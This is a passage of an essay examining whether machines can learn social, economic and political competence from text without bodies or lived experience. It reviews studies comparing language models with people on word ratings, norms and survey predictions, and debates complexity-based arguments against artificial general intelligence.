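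Members of a group can learn things that they could not learn by reading. A member can ask a colleague what she meant, suggest a bad idea and watch the reaction, or hear a secret because he has kept others. People talk differently when they know an outsider is listening. A cabinet that allowed a machine to record its meetings might hold its real arguments in the corridor. The machine would then miss those arguments because the cabinet's members did not accept it, even though it could have understood them.

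Some private talk eventually becomes public, and models can then learn from it as text. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, and Collins has published what physicists said about Weber. The delay hardly matters to a historian, and although it is a serious disadvantage in forecasting the next interest-rate decision, most human forecasters share it.

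Collins and Thorne no longer rule out giving machines this kind of access, which moves Collins some way from his position in 2008. They can imagine a model that spends years among physicists and learns from their conversation, as Collins did, although they think it would also need a general apprenticeship in physics. Scientists limit who takes part in their discussions, and Collins and Thorne fear that a model learning from everybody's speech would have no such protection against nonsense. The objection is practical, and a laboratory could meet at least part of it by choosing whom the model listens to.

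### Thinking without senses

In "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a machine might not need any sensory contact with the world to think. He asked whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna had imagined something similar, a man floating in empty space who sees and feels nothing but still knows that he exists. Chalmers thought that a pure thinker could also do mathematics. If so, the lack of senses does not by itself prove that a language model cannot think.

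His argument removes one general objection, but it does little to show that a machine could master economics or war. A pure thinker could prove theorems about bank runs without ever learning that banks exist. To learn about actual banks, it would need some connection to them. A language model has one, since people who dealt with banks wrote much of the text it learned from.

Ma and Narayanan, who think that intelligence needs grounding but not a body, also explain where a bodiless system could get its goals. They argue that a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. To have a goal, it needs something outside the symbols that makes some outcomes better than others. Living things have such a standard because they have to stay alive. But Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just one difficult, long-running goal in a complicated environment, and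 think that a sufficiently complicated digital goal could serve the same purpose. For example, gaining or losing money gives a trading program a standard of success that does not require a body.

Dreyfus answered this in 1972 by quoting the scientist Satosi Watanabe's remark that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Dreyfus thought a machine would have to consult its list of objectives at set intervals, whereas human concerns affect everything a person notices. Today's systems that learn from reward do not need to consult such a list. During training, the reward changes the parameters that determine how the system responds to its input, so it can affect what the system picks out as important. Dreyfus's stronger point is that people can discover new needs and change what they care about, while a trading program normally keeps the goal its developers gave it.

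Supporters of enactive approaches think that an agent perceives the world by acting in it, and that things matter to a living agent because it has to keep itself alive. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system can tell for itself if it is succeeding, and whether its standards of success are its own or someone else's. They argue that language models fail on both counts, because they imitate human text and rely on outside signals to evaluate their answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, comes closer. Sutton helped found that field, but he and Rafiee say it still lacks important parts of what enactive thinkers mean by experience.

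A traffic light illustrates the value of acting. A system that has only watched videos may predict correctly that red will follow yellow. If the light breaks, it doesn't know what to do, while an agent that has learned by acting can try things and observe the results. The same problem arises in a bank run. A system that has only observed withdrawals might predict how fast they will grow, but not whether a government guarantee would stop them. However, governments have guaranteed deposits many times, and economists have recorded what happened. A system can learn the effects of actions from what other people have done, as human officials mostly do, though it will know less about a measure that nobody has tried.

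The requirement that standards of success come from the agent itself is harder to apply to these fields. In the United States, Congress has told the Federal Reserve to aim for stable prices and maximum employment. A central banker there takes her goals from that mandate, not from her body's need to survive, and she would be doing her job badly if she put her own needs first. Her own experience may still help her weigh the two goals when they conflict.

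## What written language teaches about social life

Most replies to the argument assume that writing preserves much of what people learn from experience. Researchers can test this by asking language models about what people normally learn through their senses or from each other, and comparing their answers with people's. Models do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

### Words, senses and movement

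*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings covered 18 features of each word and came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters. Seven features were general, such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, including smell and sensations inside the body. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the hand or torso. The researchers asked the models how much human beings experience each thing, because the models' output had included objections that they had no body.

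The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, rated words by how good or bad the things they name are. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human averages, where 1 would mean the same order. Text evidently provides a very good record of what people like and dislike, but a much poorer one of what they do with their torsos. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about their movements, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on the experience of moving.

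GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text. Compared with the text-only models from the same companies, they improved most on vision and on features related to it, such as touch. How closely a feature was related to vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 percent in Gemini's. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not explain all of its gains. If images do help, new kinds of data can narrow the gap without giving the model a body. All four models date from 2023, and current ones may do better.

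The size of the gap between models and people depended on the feature, and there was no evidence that it depended on how concrete the word was. A model therefore won't necessarily understand "debt" because it is abstract, or misunderstand "siege" because it involves hunger and noise. Every word has features of all three kinds, but they matter to different degrees. A treaty matters because of who promised what, and hardly at all because of how a minister holds the pen. Debt also consists mainly of obligations, although owing money can make people feel sick with worry. GPT-4 matched people on sensations inside the body, but the other three models fell far short.

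A siege depends on the body more than a debt or a treaty does, but even in a siege, a commander mostly needs to know how hunger affects soldiers, such as how far they can still march. Armies have recorded such facts in miles and rations, and a model could report them correctly even if its ratings of how a siege feels were inaccurate.

Models can also learn to give better ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among English words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. However, training on similar information presented as questions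 and answers helped much less, which suggests that part of the gain was skill at the rating task.

Other researchers have studied the relations between concepts, which may carry much of their meaning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, it was right 89 percent of the time. The researchers then used the model's internal representations to predict how similar people would find pairs of words. The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations led to the same choice 52 percent of the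 time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. So a model that had never seen the objects had learned a good deal about how people group them, though far from everything.

### Colour without sight

People born blind also have to learn about colour from what others say. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn that marigolds are yellow but would never really understand colour. Experiments by Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University contradict him. The group published them as "Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults" (2021), and the US government's National Eye Institute (2021) described them.

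In one study, blind and sighted people both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about invented objects, whose colours nobody could have told them. Barratt, who covered the study for the British Psychological Society, writes that this knowledge almost certainly came from language.

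Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. They shared the sighted participants' explanation but often lacked the fact, which is the opposite of what Locke expected. People may seldom mention the colour of a banana because everyone they are talking to can see it. If so, the colour is an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

Blind people also have other knowledge of colour, though sometimes in a weaker form. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age do too, but to a lesser extent.

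Like the blind players in Collins's imitation games, these participants had other senses and a social life, so the results do not prove that text alone would be enough. But the participants did more than talk fluently, since they also reasoned correctly about objects that were new to them. People may be able to learn about poverty and combat in the same way. An official who has never been poor could learn from others why poor families avoid banks, but might miss details that nobody thought worth mentioning.

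### What models omit unless someone asks

When people think about an abstract word, they often think of particular experiences. "Art" may remind them of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested whether models do the same. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words.

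The models produced more associations with words and fewer feelings than people did. The researchers also measured whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. A second experiment, with 235 words and different categories, gave similar results, 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

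The models did much better in a third experiment, which asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related each noun to emotion, morality or social life. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.87, and larger models did better. For the 93 words in both kinds of test, models reached 78 percent of the human limit when they rated words and 32 percent when they freely listed associations.

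Models have therefore learned more about the bodily and social sides of these words than their unprompted answers suggest. In Collins and Thorne's puzzle about survivors of an apocalypse, models similarly failed to use information about hunger that they surely had. This could matter in government, where a minister who asks a model about a new law on debt collection might get a good account of contracts and courts but nothing about the shame that stops people from opening letters. She could ask about shame only if she had already thought of it.

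It is less clear that a good adviser needs typical associations. An economist asked about inflation would probably list more technical terms and fewer feelings than other people, but that wouldn't mean she understood it less. Part of the gap comes from how companies train models to answer. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without this later training were moderately closer to people, though still far from them.

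### Rating everyday behaviour

GPT-4.5's success in predicting what Americans consider appropriate is stronger evidence about social knowledge, because it concerns specific situations. The model's predictions explained 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89), and it still beat 553 of the 555 participants when restricted to whole numbers, as they were. Strimling and colleagues then tested three later models under the same restriction. Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 percent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7 percent.

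The comparison's main weakness is still that only the models had to predict the average. Someone who knew exactly what other Americans think about laughing at a job interview, but was more tolerant herself, would score badly for giving her own opinion. Even if people were trying to report a shared standard, an average of many reports is usually more accurate than a single one.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32 points with about 40 ratings each, so the standard deviation of individual ratings was about

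0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points

If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating is about 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 points from the true average, and the mean of n people's ratings is about 1.6/√n points from it. GPT-4.5 was wrong by 0.68 points on average. Setting 1.6/√n equal to 0.68 gives an n of about 5.5, so averaging five or six people's answers would be about as accurate as asking the model. That is still impressive for a system with no first-hand social experience, but beating every individual is less remarkable than it sounds. In a fairer test, people would also predict the average.

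The table shows some of the largest errors, on the scale from 0 to 9.

| Behaviour | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

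Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns or scripture, while most of the models took it to mean reading something unrelated to the service. If so, the models misinterpreted a short phrase and might have done better with "reading from a hymn book in church". The error about kissing may have a different cause. Stories contain many romantic scenes in cinemas but seldom mention the people sitting behind the couple. If that explains the error, a clearer question would not help, because the stories give a misleading picture of what people think.

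The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60 across all the scenarios. An official who checks one model's advice against another's may therefore get the same mistake from both.

### Predicting how people will react

Norms like these change slowly, and people have long written about them. Governments and parties also want to know how people will react to a new message. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They described many imaginary participants to GPT-4 and asked it to answer the survey question as each one, with or without the experiment's message. They then subtracted the average answer without the message from the average answer with it. The predicted effects had a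 correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

*Nature* later published a revised version of the study. It found that GPT-4 also did well on experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, so it was not just remembering results. But according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A high correlation does not rule this out. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use such a model to choose the best message, but that message would change opinion only about half as much as predicted.

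Zhu, Hu and colleagues applied the method to foreign policy in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026). They had GPT-4o play the participants in three earlier experiments on biases that make people more hawkish, such as rejecting a proposal because an adversary made it. Some participants decided alone, some discussed the question as equals, and some advised a leader who made the decision. The model reproduced the results for people deciding alone in all three experiments. For groups, it got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons. Coin flips would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time, so the group result is only weak evidence. GPT-4o's training data may also have included accounts of the original experiments, which appeared in 2022.

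Results from outside the United States are less encouraging. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three small models predicted each person's answers about as accurately as simple statistical formulas fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the formulas. Across countries, how realistic the simulated answers looked was only weakly related to how accurate the estimated effects were (a correlation of 0.10).

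The models were worst at predicting what people did. The experiment measured action by how much of a tedious task people completed to have trees planted. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with doing the task. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers told the model to reason from values to beliefs to actions. The simulated people acted on their opinions far more than the real ones did. People write a great deal about their opinions and perhaps less about failing to act on them, so learning from text may encourage this mistake. Larger models might avoid it, but anyone using a model to forecast a strike or a bank run should check for it.

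Forecasting a bank run also requires estimating what people believe about each other. In "Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action" (2024), Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed 125 countries and found that 69 percent of people would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but that people thought only 43 percent of others would. "Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action" tested whether models could predict the perceived figure for each country. Claude and Llama models became more accurate when the researchers gave them data on people's actual willingness to give. GPT and Gemini models became less accurate because they relied too much on that data and did not allow enough for how people misjudge each other.

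### Minorities, other cultures and individuals

A model can predict a national average well and still misrepresent the people in the country. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Bickley notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others in the *Nature* study. Members of a majority probably wrote most of a model's training text about a minority. That could be a problem, because sighted people in Collins's imitation games were bad at pretending to be blind.

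Distance from American culture has a similar effect. In "Which Humans?" (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to questions about values with survey answers from 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from American culture, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Newer models may do better, especially if the user names the country, but they have little text to learn from when a community hasn't written much. Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms, so their results don't show how well the models would predict what is appropriate at a funeral in rural Laos.

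Individuals are even harder to predict. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes tests of models that imitate particular people after receiving their answers to hundreds of questions. The models' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's, and the models often relied on stereotypes. Gupta (2026) also reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that such imitations do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. A party planning a national campaign may need only averages, but a diplomat has to persuade one foreign minister. A model might predict the minister better from twenty years of his letters and speeches than from a questionnaire, though that would need to be tested separately.

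Text contains a lot of information about what people value, what they consider appropriate and which messages influence them, but less about movement, small communities and the difference between what people say and what they do. Being able to predict a norm also doesn't ensure good judgment about when to follow it. An ambassador may know how rude most people think it is to walk out of a state dinner. She still has to decide whether to walk out after her host insults her country, and the right choice may be the one that most people would rate as inappropriate.

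## Whether social life is too complex for a machine to model

Language models learn a good deal about social life from text. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no machine could learn enough from data, however much it had. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that minds and societies are complex systems, and that no computer model can capture them well enough to reproduce human intelligence. They conclude that machines will not master language or social interaction, which would also rule out mastering economics, war and politics. Their argument is based on mathematics and physics, so it does not require premise 3's claim about bodies and lived experience. The core argument is unchanged in the second edition (2025).

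### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could build artificial general intelligence. By this they mean AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes about as well as people do with the world people live in. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
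3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here, and a clock can be complicated without being complex. Simon (2023), in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

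- **Evolution.** The system gains and loses elements, and its boundaries shift.
- **Varied interactions.** Different kinds of elements interact in different ways, and an element's function can change.
- **Overlapping forces.** All four basic physical forces usually act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path.
- **Drivenness.** A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
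- **Dependence on context.** The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- **Chaos.** Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on non-ergodicity. They explain it with a gamble devised by Ole Peters, in which a player's wealth rises by 50 percent or falls by 40 percent each round, with equal probability. The average growth factor across many players is

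0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

but a player who wins half the rounds has a growth factor per round of only

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, but a player who won exactly 50 rounds has only about half a percent of that stake left. Anyone who looked only at the average across players would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one of them.

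Training a machine learning model reduces its errors on past examples, which guarantees good performance later only if later cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith think human affairs never meet this condition.

The gamble does not support that conclusion, because its rules never change and a simple program can calculate both results. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that it does not generalize to real complex systems. Changing rules are a more serious problem for a learner. Landgrebe and Smith cite a good example in their criticism of AI tests, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. But a human central banker who relied on such a regularity would make the same mistake. A learner may also succeed even if nothing guarantees that it will.

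### Conversation, law and morality

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued for three reasons that no machine could hold a convincing conversation about whatever came up. First, dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. Second, it varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples. Third, speakers leave much of their meaning implicit, so a machine could not recover it all from their words. In their book, they predicted that machines would answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and would keep failing to understand puns.

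Part of their first reason was that a person's next remark depends on more than the previous one. Language models can take thousands of earlier tokens into account, so they are not limited to the previous remark.

The other two reasons have not held up well as predictions about ordinary conversation. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human, which could hardly have happened if it regularly missed what people implied. Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 prediction that machines would be unable to cope with word sequences absent from their training data is also false, because most conversations contain sentences that nobody has written before.

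They may mean that models fail in unfamiliar kinds of situations. The models failed Collins and Thorne's apocalypse puzzle, which supports this weaker claim. Five minutes of small talk is also much easier than a negotiation that lasts months. But ChatGPT solved Collins's new puzzle about goat droppings, so models do not fail at everything new.

Landgrebe and Smith distrust the test scores that developers publish. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, all from a well-known programming benchmark. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official answers from memory, which makes scores too high. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests cannot show that machines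 lack an ability.

They extend the point about data to ethics, arguing that nobody could collect representative examples of ethical behaviour to train a neural network. They therefore reject predictions that machines with superior moral reasoning will replace courts and elections. Judging by GPT-4.5's estimates of what Americans consider appropriate, the available examples seem good enough for everyday norms. Difficult legal and moral cases pose more of a problem because they often differ from earlier cases in some important way, but a judge who faces a new kind of case has no representative sample either.

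### Impossible or very difficult

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks the book shows much less than it claims. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes the claim that no known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first.

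Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, as in the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They appeal instead to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and to the lack of any promising proposal. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that success would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Such a revolution could be very unlikely and still be possible.

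The 2026 essay is closer to Rapaport's position. It replies to an argument based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is unproven, and that nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. They call this the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, yet conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. That conclusion follows only if there is no other way to build one, as premise 2 of their argument asserts.

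Rapaport rejects that premise. He thinks an AI needs to perform within the range of human ability but may do so by different means. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist does not need to track every atom of gas in the balloon and would find the extra information distracting.

Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, an AI could have human-level intelligence without being an exact copy of any person.

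Simon also questions the central claim that complex systems cannot be modelled. He grants that even some much simpler systems, such as three bodies attracting each other by gravity, cannot be solved exactly. Scientists approximate instead, and he sees no proof that complex systems can never be approximated well enough. His example of NASA's recent missions to asteroids does not help much with markets, because forecasts can affect markets but not an asteroid's path. His more relevant reply is that neural networks also show several of the seven features, especially during training, so complexity may not separate brains from machines.

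### Coping without a complete model

Competence in economics, war or politics does not require a complete model of the field, since competent people do not have one. A general does not know what every soldier will do, and a finance minister cannot calculate how every household will respond to a tax.

Simon argues that people deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes by using rough and often mistaken models, some of which run on computers. If this counts as coping, rough models are enough. If it does not, people cannot cope either, and their failure is no reason to think less of machines. Rapaport adds that a person may respond badly in an emergency or miss a pun, and asks why an AI would have to do better.

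Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But a general who improvises brilliantly has usually had decades of training, besides growing up among other people. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the brain is entirely physical, so they still have to explain why no machine could do what it does.

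A better defence is that engineers who want to build something as capable as a general need to know what to build, whereas the general already has his brain and doesn't need a model of it. This would be a strong objection if engineers had to write down how a general thinks, but developers of language models leave that work to training.

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this does not guarantee that training will find the right function, or that the right function will stay the same. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare machine emulations of the mind to weather forecasts because both are only partial. Sailors and farmers rely on forecasts anyway. Whether a partial model is good enough depends on the task, and people can test that one task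 at a time.

### A ceiling for everyone

A weaker claim about complexity is more plausible: it limits how much any intelligence can achieve, whether human or artificial. The reason is that errors in predicting a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error of ε stays within an acceptable error of Δ for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. Suppose that errors double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate then extends the forecast by only 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

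Heninger and Johnson point out that a limit on an arbitrarily intelligent system also applies to anything less intelligent. Such a limit therefore does not support the view that mastery requires a human body. Landgrebe and Smith claim that people can do something machines cannot, but a limit on both makes it easier for machines to match people. Having been hungry or afraid does not help a finance minister measure the state of the world economy more precisely.

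The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this idea to leadership in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over …* (2022). They argue that greater skill at processing information helps less the further ahead a plan extends, until even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to be a great advantage in engineering, where people can evaluate each piece of work, but to help much less in setting strategy for the next decade.

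They also think that long-range strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A system rewarded only at the end would rarely learn anything useful. It also couldn't rerun an election to try a different strategy, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

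Barak and Edelman support their view with cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. The table shows how far each occupation's average score was above the general average.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |

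Some argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in intelligence, about three standard deviations above average, but their average score is lower. This is weak evidence because, as one reader replied, voters and company boards also select for other qualities, which lowers leaders' average score even if intelligence helps at every level. We can also infer little from these scores about abilities far beyond the human range.

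Vanessa Kosoy made a more basic objection in the online discussion with Barak and Edelman. She argued that chaos erases information about the past in systems that stay within fixed bounds, such as the weather, but economies and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so a good strategist could exploit lasting trends. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule can capture the predictable trend, and the rest is noise in the long run. His answer may be true of economic growth as a whole, but it is less convincing when a country has to choose which technology to invest in.

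Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that acting well is different from predicting well. An expert pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. A central bank does not need to know what inflation will be in ten years, since it can change interest rates every few weeks. A commander can hold troops in reserve to deal with the small mishaps that upset plans, which Clausewitz called friction. Machines that detect changes sooner and respond faster might therefore have an advantage even where nobody can predict far ahead. They would still need accurate short-term predictions and would have to keep intervening, because a chaotic system soon drifts off course when left alone.

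### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict individual lives. The organizers gave teams data from a study that had followed American families since a child's birth. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent or other caregiver had lost a job. The organizers then checked the predictions against results they had held back.

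All 160 teams predicted poorly. Even the best predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, which suggests that better algorithms alone would not have helped much. Salganik and colleagues compared only statistical models, though, so their results do not show whether a social worker who knew the families would have done better.

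Later research suggests that the limit depends on the outcome and the data. For "The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks" (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same study and concluded that many life outcomes will remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. But in "Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives" (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on detailed Danish health and work records, and it predicted early deaths considerably better than existing methods.

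Governments often need to predict totals rather than individual lives, and totals can be much easier to predict. A city may be able to estimate how many families will lose their homes next year, and build enough shelters, without knowing which families.

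## Economics: prices, experience and AI in business

Many economic decisions depend on details that totals leave out. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called these details knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of an idle machine, another knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies, and a shipper earns his living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and Hayek thought it could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians add together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

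The man on the spot knows things that a distant system working from data does not, which seems to support premise 3. But Hayek also had to explain how somebody who sees only his own corner of the economy can act sensibly, and he answered that such a person can rely on prices.

### What a tin buyer needs to know

Hayek asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, either because a source of supply has failed or because somebody has found a new use for it. In an example with invented numbers, three manufacturers buy tin at $30 a kilogram. The first has no substitute and would pay up to $50. The second would switch to aluminium if tin cost more than $34, and the third if it cost more than $31. Buyers compete for the remaining tin until the price reaches $36. The second and third manufacturers then switch, which leaves tin for the first. Their demand for aluminium raises its price, so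 its other users economize too.

None of the three has to know why tin became scarce. Hayek compared producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He also wrote that people constantly use "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand", which counts against premise 2. A purchasing program that orders aluminium whenever tin costs more than $34 responds to the shortage just as well as a manager who has visited the mine.

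However, somebody had to work out the figure of $34, and somebody near the mine had to act on the news before the price could move. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in "On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" (1980) that if prices reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather any, and so prices could not reflect it. Markets therefore need some participants who have information that prices don't yet reflect.

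Those participants do not have to be human. A sensor can detect an idle machine, and a satellite can photograph lorries leaving a mine. Hayek's argument is about where knowledge is, and an economist in a distant capital lacks local knowledge just as a language model does. The argument works better against one system running a whole economy than against thousands of systems that each work in one warehouse. A machine in a warehouse would still miss whatever people there keep to themselves, such as a foreman's plan to resign.

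### Whether living through a crisis improves judgement

Economists have measured how people's pasts affect their financial decisions. *Depression Babies* (2011), by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, used data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked American households about their savings and investments. People who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put less of their money into them. Malmendier and Nagel compared people in the same year and allowed for age and household characteristics. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the probability of owning stocks by roughly 10 percentage points.

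They measured experience as a weighted average of the returns in each year of a person's life. The weight on the return k years ago is proportional to

(age − k)^λ

where a positive λ means that recent years count more. Suppose for simplicity that λ is 1. For someone aged 60 in 1970, the crash year of 1931 then counts 21/59, or about 36 percent, as much as 1969. For someone born in 1935 it counts for nothing, although both people can look up what happened in 1931. NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the impression that such experiences leave as fading "only very slowly".

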